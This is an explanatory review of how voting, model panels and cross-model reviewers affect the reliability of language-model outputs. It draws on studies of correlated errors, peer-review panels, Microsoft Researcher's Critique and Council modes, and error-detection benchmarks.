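LEAD starts with a vote and accepts a unanimous answer. If the replies differ, it prompts the model for the next eight moves, starting once from the current position and once from the position before it. It keeps only sequences that agree with the moves already made, and counts each one's answer for the current move as a vote until one answer leads by three. This helps because a move can be hard to get right when it comes first in a reply but easy when it comes in the middle. GPT-5.2 got one move right in half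 of its samples when the reply started at that move, and in all of them when the reply started two moves earlier.

The method used almost five times as many tokens as ordinary voting on o4-mini's largest puzzle. It also detects a hard move only if the first replies disagree. On the largest puzzles for GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-235B, those replies were so often unanimous and wrong that the researchers increased the initial vote to 70 samples.

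The comparison leaves out MAKER's step of discarding suspicious replies. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that this step would catch mistakes a model makes confidently. But on the hardest moves they examined, o4-mini's main mistake was to drop a red checker from a long row, and GPT-5.2's was to add a blue one. A program that counted the checkers, as MAKER's program counts the disks, would have rejected those replies without knowing the right move. An exact rule can therefore remove some of the systematic errors that voting would confirm. The hardest moves also differed between models, so a vote among different models might help too.

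### What the puzzle provided

Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, and the puzzle already divides into single moves. Every reply has a short answer that a program can compare exactly with the others. The right answers are known in advance, which made it easy to measure the error rate and choose k. A conventional program is a more natural tool for this puzzle than a language model, and Pushkin and Abbé cite evidence that models that fail to write out the moves of such puzzles can write a short program that produces them.

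The same Cognizant team also tried having the model divide up the task itself. Some calls propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, and other calls vote on the proposals. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model no longer needs a supplied plan, but multiplication still has exact answers. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) names planning and idea generation as the next step, and these rarely produce matching answers to count.

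Later work applied step-by-step voting to another regular task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a fixed-length code. The calculation takes 196 calls to simple operations, and the model must carry four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. In the hardest version, a second copy of the model performed each operation, and a majority vote over three samples decided the result. The second copy's typical mistake was to subtract the wrong multiple of 2^32 from a sum, and voting removed almost all of these errors.

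Most of the remaining failures came from the first copy, which no vote checked. It put numbers in the wrong order, repeated calls or stopped early. In seven long runs it skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64. Adding a vote might not correct such a regular error, but a program that counted the rounds would prevent it. MAKER avoids the problem because an ordinary program passes the position from call to call.

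Dividing a task into small parts also reduces the need for a powerful model. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) tested nine models, from a tiny one to a leading commercial one, and all nine scored the same on tasks that the researchers had divided this way. Stronger models still did better on the one task that could not be divided. MAKER probably succeeded with a cheap model because its task was divided into small steps, so its success is little evidence of how such a model would do on work that nobody knows how to divide.

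### When steps check one another

MAKER checks each move by repeating it, and no later move tests an earlier one. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) analyses systems in which the checks connect different parts of a task. It uses mathematics from low-density parity-check codes, which recover lost data from many small, overlapping checks.

In the model, a task consists of claims that are either true or false, such as "step 3 of this proof is valid". One agent examines each claim and either reports the truth or abstains. Other agents check small groups of claims. Three things can go wrong: an agent abstains, a checker returns no verdict, or a message gets lost.

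One example is a four-step proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, in which step 3 wrongly rewrites 2k + 2j as 2(k + j + 1). The agents for steps 1 and 2 confirm their steps, but those for steps 3 and 4 abstain. A checker that covers steps 1 and 4 reports a pass, which means that every step it covers is valid, including step 4. Another checker, covering steps 1 to 3, reports a failure. Since steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, the flaw must be in step 3. A failure locates the flaw only if all the other steps in the group are known to be valid. If the agent for step 2 had also abstained, the failure could have come from step 2 or step 3.

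A technique called density evolution predicts how many claims stay unresolved as messages go back and forth. The calculation is simplest for parity checks, which report whether the number of true claims in a group is odd or even. Suppose each check covers six claims and each claim belongs to three checks. A check can settle a claim only if it knows the other five. If a share x of the messages to the checks is blank, the chance of this is (1 − x)^5. A claim's message to one check stays blank if its own agent abstained, which happens with probability ε, and neither of its other two checks settles it. The blank share in the next round is therefore

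ε × (1 − (1 − x)^5)².

If 30% of the agents abstain at first, the share of blanks falls to 21%, 14%, 9%, 4% and 1% over five rounds. If half abstain, it stops falling at about 45%. The boundary between these two outcomes is near 43%, so a small improvement in the agents can make a large difference there but very little elsewhere.

Where information gets lost also matters. In a calculation where 40% of agents abstained, 14.6% of claims stayed unresolved when checkers also failed to return a verdict 10% of the time, compared with 33.2% when checkers always answered but 10% of messages were lost. Fixing the hand-over between agents would therefore help that system more than using a more reliable checker. These predictions hold for networks where the checks form few short loops. In simulations with many short loops, up to 4.7 times as many claims stayed unresolved as predicted.

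Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik include MAKER among their applications but call the match structural, because MAKER's votes are repeated samples, not logical checks between steps. Their theory also assumes that any answer an agent gives is correct, and it leaves out correlated failures. It is therefore a better fit for proof checkers and test programs that sometimes time out than for language models that give confident wrong answers. They recommend auditing a sample of the answers first and using the theory only if a negligible share are wrong.

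### How far single models get now

Cognizant said that single models fail after hundreds of steps, and presented MAKER as a way past that limit. It cited tests by Apple researchers in which Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle beyond about eight disks (255 moves). Those models are now old, and the number of steps a model can complete depends on its accuracy at each step. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99% it is 6,931.

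*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a sharp collapse on longer puzzles, in tests that included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. In the MD5 experiment, where an ordinary program did the arithmetic, gpt-oss-120b got the right result in 21 of the 34 runs it finished on one provider's service. Another 71 runs there produced no result, though some were development runs that the researchers had stopped. The model needed its earlier reasoning to keep track of the numbers, and runs without it usually failed within the first 24 calls. MAKER can discard all earlier reasoning because the prompt contains everything needed for the next move.

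Newer models still lose accuracy over much shorter sequences when each step is harder. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) asked models to write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event causes the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on scenes with 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The drop was much smaller when the same model worked through Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding tool. The software around a model can therefore change how many steps it completes correctly, so step counts are hard to interpret without knowing what the steps were and which tools the model used.

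*Openhagen Worlds* (2026) tested a frontier model on simulated scientific investigations. The model solved most of the short ones but only 8 of the 14 with eight stages, while a scripted program solved 13. In 29 of the 32 failed runs on still longer investigations, the model left space unused in its notebook. Voting on later steps would not have recovered a measurement the model hadn't written down, because every voter would have been missing it.

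## Panels of different models: a law benchmark and 1,404 conference papers

MAKER's voters were all copies of one model, so they could make the same mistakes. Models from different companies share fewer mistakes, but combining them in a panel helps less than their different origins would suggest, and one good model often does better than the whole panel.

### Fifteen models answer questions on Colombian law

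*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from a dozen developers on 305 multiple-choice questions, each with four options and one right answer. Students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialist lawyers reviewed them. The models had no internet access.

| Who answers | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model | 90.5% |
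| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 | 85.6% to 86.9% |
| Majority vote of all 15 models | 84.3% |
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Command R, the weakest model | 57.7% |
| At least one of the 15 models | 98.4% |

Majority voting beat the average model by almost 10 points and did better than 11 of the 15, so it helped a lot compared with picking a model at random. It lost to the top four, partly because it gave Command R's answers the same weight as Gemini's. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help, because the models fail together, but a team that can't tell which model is best would gain from it. A team that has tested the models on its own questions would do better to use the best one.

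Shared errors still greatly reduced the panel's accuracy. Fifteen independent voters with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority on about 98% of the questions. When the models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, although each question had three wrong options.

The last row of the table may partly reflect luck rather than knowledge that a better voting rule could use. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of the questions.

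Some of the shared errors came from the test itself, since a missing document or a faulty question can make models from different developers fail together. All 15 models missed five questions, and three or fewer answered each of another 22 correctly. One of the hardest questions asked about an official resolution that the prompt did not include. Another depended on a 2024 ruling that was probably too recent for the models' training data, and a third had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

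The researchers also grouped the models by how often they chose the same option. The groups reflected ability more than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 next to Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weak evidence about shared errors because the measure also counts correct answers, and accurate models agree on those anyway.

Other panels have had similar trouble beating their best member. Kohli compared a panel of nine judges with the best single judge on three datasets. The panel won by 0.2 points on one and lost by 2.5 and 6.5 points on the others. But *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 judges, made up of combinations of models and prompts, beat each of its members at checking product data for online shops. By the effective-votes formula, those 21 judges were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

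### Eight models review conference papers

Reviewing a research paper is closer to checking a long report, since both require finding the weaknesses and judging how much they matter. Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, had up to eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The conferences' records supplied the human reviews, discussions and final decisions for comparison.

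Individually, the models' scores agreed with those of human reviewers about as closely as human reviewers agreed with one another. Pooling the models helped much less than pooling people would have. All eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' errors. Their combined reviews still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised.

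On scores alone, the panel came close to an ordinary committee, since such conferences commonly assign three reviewers to each paper. But adding more models of this kind would bring little further improvement, and a reader of eight similar reviews would not see what all eight had missed.

The researchers then took the models through the later stages of peer review: the authors' reply, a discussion among the reviewers, and a decision by an area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews. The models' ratings moved closer together but, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), no closer to the human ratings. Using models from different makers did not prevent this convergence, and much the same happens when copies of one model debate.

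The shared errors also affected decisions about papers. Newsroom America reports a test in which nine AI systems acted as area chair. All nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of the papers when they read AI-written reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The same systems made both sets of decisions, so the difference came from the reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a paper that the conference had rejected, but a majority recommended rejecting it after reading the human reviews.

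Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including choosing more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores.

### Agreement with people is a rough yardstick

The study measures agreement with human reviewers and conferences, both of which can be wrong. Its main count of missed weaknesses does not credit the models for valid problems that only they found. A second group of human reviewers would also miss some of the weaknesses that the first group named, so part of the 33% to 47% reflects ordinary variation between reviewers.

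That variation is large. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) examined 36,464 submissions to ICLR 2027, a major machine-learning conference, each with three human reviews. One reviewer's rating had a rank correlation of 0.20 with the average of the other two (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation). In a sample of 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had a correlation of 0.44 with the average of two reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a single human. The samples were small, and the margin of error for this difference just includes zero.

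Noisy human ratings can also make models' errors look more alike than they are. If reviewers happened to underrate a paper, every model that rated it fairly would seem too generous. The same effect would apply to human reviewers scored against those ratings, so the finding that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans' is more informative than the models' correlation alone.

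Some evidence suggests that when the models disagree with humans, the models' judgments are often better. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which editors and authors had considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. The paper also cites two earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Human reviewers made more detailed and varied points on 119 medical articles, while two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI preferred most aspects of the AI reviews on 40 cardiology manuscripts.

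Both findings can be true. Each AI review may be better than a typical human review, even if eight AI reviews together cover less than their number suggests. For a validation checkpoint, the quality of one review is a poor guide to how much a second would add.

### Measuring how often models fail together

Researchers report shared errors on several scales, and a number from one can be badly misleading on another.

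In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used published answers from 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and from 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On Helm, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

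This measure shows how easily a false majority can form around one wrong answer, but not how often both models are wrong. It is also useless for checkers that only accept or reject, because each item has only one possible wrong verdict, so two wrong checkers always agree.

For accepting and rejecting, the natural measure is the ordinary correlation between errors, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct verdict. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how it combines with the error rates. If two checkers accept shares p₁ and p₂ of all false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a share

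p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap that independent checkers would have by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. Suppose each checker accepts 20% of false claims. Both accept 4% if their errors are independent, and 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Replacing one checker to bring the correlation down to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but using checkers that each accept only 15% of false claims reduces it to 6.8%, so in this example a moderate improvement in accuracy helps more than the added variety.

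The researchers measured the correlations in this example on 15 open models. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so which two models were paired mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

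Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each of two models separately judges a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must have accepted the same false one. In the models' written answers, this test found 30% to 78% of the shared errors, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because those answers are consistent.

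### Hidden scores and a limit for large panels

Li and Hai (2026) use a different kind of correlation in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on four tasks with known answers: whether evidence supports a claim, whether a mathematical solution is right, whether a program works, and whether an answer is true or a popular misconception. Each model voted four times on every item, once giving its most likely answer and three times answering with some randomness.

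The analysis assumes that a model gives each item a hidden score and errs when the score falls on the wrong side of a cutoff. The latent correlation is the correlation between two models' hidden scores. For repeated votes by one model, its median was 1.00, which explains why a majority of three such votes was hardly better than one vote. For open models from different families, its average was about 0.6.

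*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) explains that the effective-votes formula needs the observed correlation between errors. This is lower than the latent correlation because two models' hidden scores can move together while only one crosses the cutoff. The next table converts a latent correlation of 0.6 to an observed one, assuming the hidden scores follow a normal distribution and both models have the same error rate.

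| Error rate of each model | Observed correlation | Most independent votes a panel can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| 20% | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 5% | 0.27 | 3.6 |

Putting 0.6 straight into the formula would give a ceiling of 1.7 votes and underrate the panel in every row. The converted figures fit the correlations that other researchers observed directly. Kohli measured 0.39 among nine judges, which gives a ceiling of about 2.6 votes, and *SynthAVE* found 0.34 between judges from different families. The 0.6 figure therefore differs from these mostly because it is on a different scale.

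The latent correlation does have a use of its own, because it gives the error rate of a very large panel. Li and Hai split each hidden score into a part common to all models and a part particular to one. As the panel grows, the particular parts cancel out, and the majority is wrong exactly when the common part is enough to make most of the models err. If each model is right with probability p and the latent correlation is ρ, the majority's error rate approaches

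Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For models that are right 80% of the time with a latent correlation of 0.6, this comes to 14%. Even an endless panel would only cut the error rate from 20% to 14%.

A panel can require more approvals than a majority when accepting a bad item is the worse mistake, or fewer when rejecting a good one is worse. Li and Hai chose the required number using half the items and tested it on the other half. They measured weighted error by adding the share of good items rejected to a weighted share of bad items accepted, with five different weights. Compared with a majority rule, adjusting the number of approvals to these weights while treating the votes as independent reduced the average weighted error by 13%. Accounting for correlations between votes reduced it by another 3%. Most of the improvement therefore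 came from deciding which mistake matters more, which doesn't require knowing the correlations.

### Shared makers, accurate models and hard questions

Having different makers only weakly predicts that two models will make different errors. Kim and colleagues estimated what predicts whether two models choose the same wrong answer. On Helm, agreement was 2 percentage points higher when the models shared a maker, and more than 13 points higher when both were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared maker added about 7 points, a shared base architecture about 8, and higher accuracy in both models about 5.

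The questions may explain part of the effect of accuracy. The few errors a strong model still makes tend to be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key, and other strong models tend to get these questions wrong too. Whatever the cause, the errors that remain after an upgrade may be harder for the panel to notice.

Models from different makers can also be very similar. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Other evidence on the effect of model family is mixed. *SynthAVE* found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them, but Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on how models misjudged bad items after adjusting for ability and task.

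Software engineers faced the same problem forty years ago. Some safety-critical systems run several versions of a program, written by separate teams, and act on the majority's output. This only works well if the versions fail on different inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simplified antimissile system that decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

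Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Yet two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and eight failed together on two inputs. The students had not copied from one another, but several made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder.

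Differences in question difficulty can by themselves make two models' errors correlate. Suppose each model gets 10% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones wrong, half the questions are hard, and the models' errors are independent within each difficulty level. Across the whole test, each model is wrong 30% of the time, so independent errors would make both wrong on 9% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 13%, which is a correlation of 0.19.

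Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, argues that question difficulty accounts for most of the overlap between language models. On 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models was 0.50 after allowing for chance, but the remaining correlation was about zero after adjusting for each question's difficulty. This is a small working paper, and the adjustment estimates difficulty from the models' own failures, so it cannot distinguish a hard question from one on which every model learned the same popular mistake. The distinction would not help a checkpoint, because its checkers would miss the error in either case.

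Estimates of quantities show the models' shared bias more directly, because each error has a size and a direction. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 small and mid-sized open models to 529 questions that can only be answered with an estimate. Errors correlated at 0.91 between two answers from the same model and at 0.59 between answers from different models. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its typical error by only 1.7%.

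All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, as if pulled towards about one or two million. But this shared bias explained only about a sixth of the error that a model repeated from one answer to the next. Similar training text and the wording of the questions may explain some of the rest. Mistakes in the answer key seem to play a small part.

In this experiment, teams of different but similarly accurate models made errors 6.6% smaller than teams of copies of a single model. However, none of the 4,928 mixtures tested was significantly better than a team of copies of the best model.

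### Choosing models that differ

If the maker's name is a poor guide, a team could compare how the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026) did this with file compression in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They gave 38 models 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compressed together than separately.

Suppose each of two responses takes 400 bytes when compressed alone. If both together take 600 bytes, the second response adds 200 bytes, half its own compressed size, and the distance is 0.5. If they take 780 bytes together, they share almost nothing that the compressor can use, and the distance is 0.95. Length and the mix of characters also affect the distance. To remove their influence, the researchers shuffled the bytes within each response, measured the distances again, and kept only the part of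 the original distance that the shuffled distances did not predict, which reflects how the models order and structure their text.

They then compared this distance with the models' errors on ten benchmarks. Pairs of models whose writing differed more shared somewhat fewer wrong answers, even after adjustment for accuracy and similarity in meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Differences in meaning predicted shared errors less well.

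To test how much this helps when models vote, Tieman and Markou scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and picked the 200 most varied. They compared these with other groups whose members were about equally accurate. A group gave an answer only if at least three members agreed on it.

| Out of 100 questions | Varied groups | Comparison groups |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72.4 | 71.6 |
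| Wrong answers | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| No majority | 16.2 | 15.7 |

Choosing varied models removed about one wrong answer in ten. Given the margin of error, the reduction could be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.17 wrong answers per 100 questions, so the true benefit could be quite small. The benefit also depends on the voting rule, because when four of the five models had to agree, the varied groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

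The method is easy to try because it needs no answer key and no access to the models' internal workings. But it depends on the compression program, and the relationship weakened with two common ones, gzip and bzip2. Tieman and Markou tested it only on questions with fixed answers, not on reviews or long reports. They attribute the modest gain partly to having few dissimilar models to choose from. The 38 models came from 20 providers, but their responses differed little in meaning or structure.

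## One model drafts and another reviews: Microsoft's Researcher

A program can count a panel's answers or average its scores, but it cannot combine long research reports this way. In March 2026, Microsoft added a different arrangement to Researcher, an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes a report with citations. One model writes the report, and a model from another company reviews it.

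### Critique and Council

Microsoft's announcement, gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), describes two modes. In Critique, a GPT model from OpenAI plans the task, searches for sources and writes a draft. A Claude model from Anthropic then checks whether the sources are reputable, the report fully answers the request, and every key claim has a precise citation. Claude writes the improved report itself, whereas some systems send the draft back for another attempt until a checker approves it. Microsoft nevertheless wants Claude not to become "a second author". The announcement mentions no further check on Claude's version, so a mistake that Claude introduces could reach the user.

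In Council, a GPT model and a Claude model research the question separately and each write a full report. A third model compares the reports and adds a cover letter describing where they agree, where they differ and what appears in only one. If the models disagree about a figure, the user can see both versions, whereas in Critique, Claude resolves the disagreement during the rewrite.

Both modes are still previews. According to Microsoft's support pages for Critique and Model Council, they are available only to members of Frontier, an early-access programme. An organisation's administrator must also allow Anthropic's models, and neither mode has its own switch, according to Microsoft's *MC1265765* (2026), a notice to administrators. Microsoft first planned the general release of Critique for July, but its roadmap entry, *RM558538* (2026), now gives December 2026. Council was also originally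 planned for July, according to Microsoft's *RM553213* (2026), and in August Microsoft still listed it as in development.

### The DRACO test

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten fields, including medicine, law and finance. The tasks in *DRACO* (Zhong and colleagues, 2026) are based on requests to Perplexity, a rival research service. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria for each task, such as a figure that the report must state correctly. A language model judges whether a report meets each criterion, and the weighted results give a score from 0 to 100. Microsoft ran the Critique test itself, with GPT-5.2 as the judge, and took the other systems' scores from the DRACO paper.

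| System | DRACO score, judged by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique | 57.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.4 |
| Perplexity Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.5 | 43.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with basic search and code tools | 42.7 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 37.8 |
| OpenAI Deep Research (o3) | 31.7 |

The lead of 7.0 points has a standard error of 1.9, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The scores mean little outside this comparison because they depend on which model does the judging. Perplexity's best system got 50.4 from GPT-5.2, 70.5 from Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, although all three judges ranked it first among the systems in the paper.

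Winning on a competitor's benchmark is more impressive than winning on one's own, but DRACO does not obviously favour Perplexity. Zhong and colleagues started from requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's answers, and experts revised any task on which Perplexity scored above 90%. The comparison also omits a strong rival, OpenAI's newer Deep Research based on GPT-5, as The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* points out.

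### How much of the lead comes from the reviewer

This comparison is a poor measure of how much reviewing helps. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.7 with basic tools and 50.4 inside Perplexity's product, so the software around the model added 7.7 points. When Perplexity replaced Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, its score rose by 7.1 points. Either difference is as large as Critique's lead over Perplexity, so better search or a newer model, rather than the reviewer, could explain the whole lead. Zhong and colleagues warn that differences in tools make it hard to credit any one component.

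Microsoft's other comparison, between Researcher with Critique and Researcher with a single model, is much more useful. With Critique, Researcher scored 3.33 points higher for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 higher for presentation and 2.58 higher for factual accuracy. The total improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten fields, all except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which ask for information that is hard to find.

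The announcement does not explain what a point means. Smith (2026), in *Microsoft Refines Research Agent's Depth, Quality By Tapping Anthropic and OpenAI Models*, reports the same gains as 32% for breadth and depth and 46% for presentation, which implies starting values of about 10 and 7. Those are implausibly low for scores out of 100, so they are probably weighted points that count towards a larger total. About half of DRACO's criteria concern factual accuracy and only a seventh concern presentation, so if the points are on a common scale, the 2.58-point gain in accuracy is a much smaller relative improvement than the 3.04-point gain in presentation.

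Even this comparison lacks an important control, because the announcement gives no result for a GPT model that reviews its own draft. A reviewed report gets a second round of computation, so nobody can tell whether the benefit comes from using a different company's model or just from reviewing the draft. The debate experiments used the reflection control to make this distinction.

DRACO is also a poor test of whether a reviewer catches false statements. Of the roughly 20 accuracy criteria per task, nearly all reward a report for including an expected fact, and on average fewer than one penalises a false claim. The score rises if Claude adds a missing fact or corrects an expected one, but the accuracy score probably stays the same if Claude deletes an invented statistic that the experts didn't list. The results therefore give neither a false-acceptance rate nor a false-alarm rate for Critique,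 and a team using Critique as a validation checkpoint would have to measure both.

### Whether the reviewer should see the draft

Claude reads GPT's draft before judging it, which may make some errors harder to notice. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MARCH* that a checker given the question, the documents and the answer together tends to judge whether the answer is coherent instead of comparing it with the evidence, as it should. They call this confirmation bias.

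Suppose a report gives a company's 2025 revenue as €4.2 billion, but its source gives that figure for 2024 and €3.9 billion for 2025. A reviewer that has read the report may search the source for "4.2", find it and approve the sentence. A reviewer given only the source and the question "What was the revenue in 2025?" will more likely answer €3.9 billion, because it has no reason to look for 4.2.

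MARCH works in this second way, with three roles. A Solver answers a question from a set of documents. A Proposer splits the answer into small questions, each paired with the reply that the Solver's answer implies. A Checker receives the questions and the documents, but not the Solver's answer or the paired replies. It answers each question several times, and the majority reply is used. A program then compares the Checker's replies with the paired ones.

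One model plays all three roles, and Li and colleagues use the comparison to train it. The model receives the full penalty if even one reply differs, which worked better than a penalty proportional to the share of mismatches. The training needs no answer key because it relies only on whether the two readings of the documents agree. In practice, the researchers concentrated on numbers, which models often misquote and a program can easily compare.

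They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and had a larger model judge whether its answers were consistent with the evidence. Its average score on two tests, RAGTruth and FaithBench, rose from 55% to 75%. On FACTS Grounding, which tests whether a long document fully supports an answer, its score rose from 57% to 85% with one set of training questions and to 80% with another. These gains are large but probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose which version to report by its average score on the evaluation tests.

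The results show that this kind of training works, but the main experiments do not compare a Checker that cannot see the draft with one that can. The case for hiding the draft therefore rests mostly on the argument about confirmation bias. The Solver and the Checker are also the same model, so both may misread a passage in the same way, and hiding the draft does not prevent this.

A blind checker also cannot notice what a draft leaves out, because all its questions come from the draft. This matters more for research reports than for short answers. If a report on a drug never mentions a serious side effect, no question about side effects reaches the Checker. Critique's reviewer has the request and the whole draft, so it can look for such gaps, which fits the finding that Critique's largest gain was in breadth and depth. The two methods could work together, with a blind check of the figures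 and a separate reviewer for completeness. If the reviewer rewrites the report, the blind check should come afterwards so that it covers the changes.

### Why a supported answer can be false

A checker can work with even less information than MARCH's does. Grainulation's *Verify, Then Vote* (2026), a small experiment from November, gave its checker only one sentence stating an answer and one passage cited for it. The checker had to decide whether the passage supported the answer, contradicted it or did not contain enough information to tell.

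Five small open models searched Wikipedia or research abstracts, answered 1,000 questions and cited up to three passages each. The checker was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. A fixed rule started with the most common answer and switched to another only if the checker had found support for it in a cited passage. Accuracy rose from 77.1% with a simple majority vote to 85.0%. The rule corrected 91 of the vote's wrong answers and changed 12 of its right answers to wrong ones. A small part of the gain came from breaking ties differently.

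Most of the corrections depended on the cited passages. When Grainulation removed the passages or replaced them with unrelated text, 76 of the 91 corrections disappeared.

But the checker tests only whether a source supports the answer. Grainulation gives the example of a passage that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. A perfectly accurate checker would find that the passage supports the answer "Sydney", although the capital is Canberra. A passage can also be out of date, or true of a different year from the one in the question. Critique's reviewer is supposed to prefer reputable sources, which makes this kind of error less likely, but it still has to judge which sources deserve trust, and a reputable source can be wrong.

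Before the experiment, Grainulation decided that the rule could spoil at most 5% of right answers. On questions where the models gave a mix of right and wrong answers, the vote was right 376 times, and the rule spoiled 3.2% of those answers. Allowing for chance, the true rate could have been as high as 5.5%, so the rule failed. A revised rule kept the starting answer whenever a source supported it. With five new models, it corrected 73 answers and spoiled 3, which met the limit. But the questions were the same, so the revised rule still needs to be tested on new ones.

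Restricting what the checker saw also reduced accuracy. When Sonnet saw all the answers and passages and chose one directly, it was right on 93.9% of the mixed questions, compared with 86.5% for the original rule. Choosing directly cost 1.4 cents per question instead of 2.1. Sonnet may have already known many of the answers, so the result may not hold for questions that are also hard for the checker.

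The narrow check does leave a better record. Grainulation had stored every verdict, so it could work out what the rule would have chosen with each model left out in turn. The 3,510 new decisions took 23 seconds and required no further calls to a language model. The chosen answer changed in 9.4% of them.

### How well current models find errors

Both kinds of reviewer depend on a model's ability to recognise a mistake. Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, measured this ability in November with HALUCHECK, a benchmark in English and Chinese. They had language models change a name, alter a number or invent a detail in factual passages, so they knew where each error was. Fourteen models without access to sources then judged whether passages contained an error.

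A right verdict earned one point and "uncertain" earned half a point, so a model that always answered "uncertain" would score 50%, the same as one that guessed. The table shows the results on English passages for six of the models. The fourth column leaves out the uncertain cases and is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Score | Answered "uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict |
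|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 16.6% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.5% | 0.9% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1% | 8.5% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3% | 15.8% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.3% | 55.6% | 84% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.8% | 1.6% | 55% |

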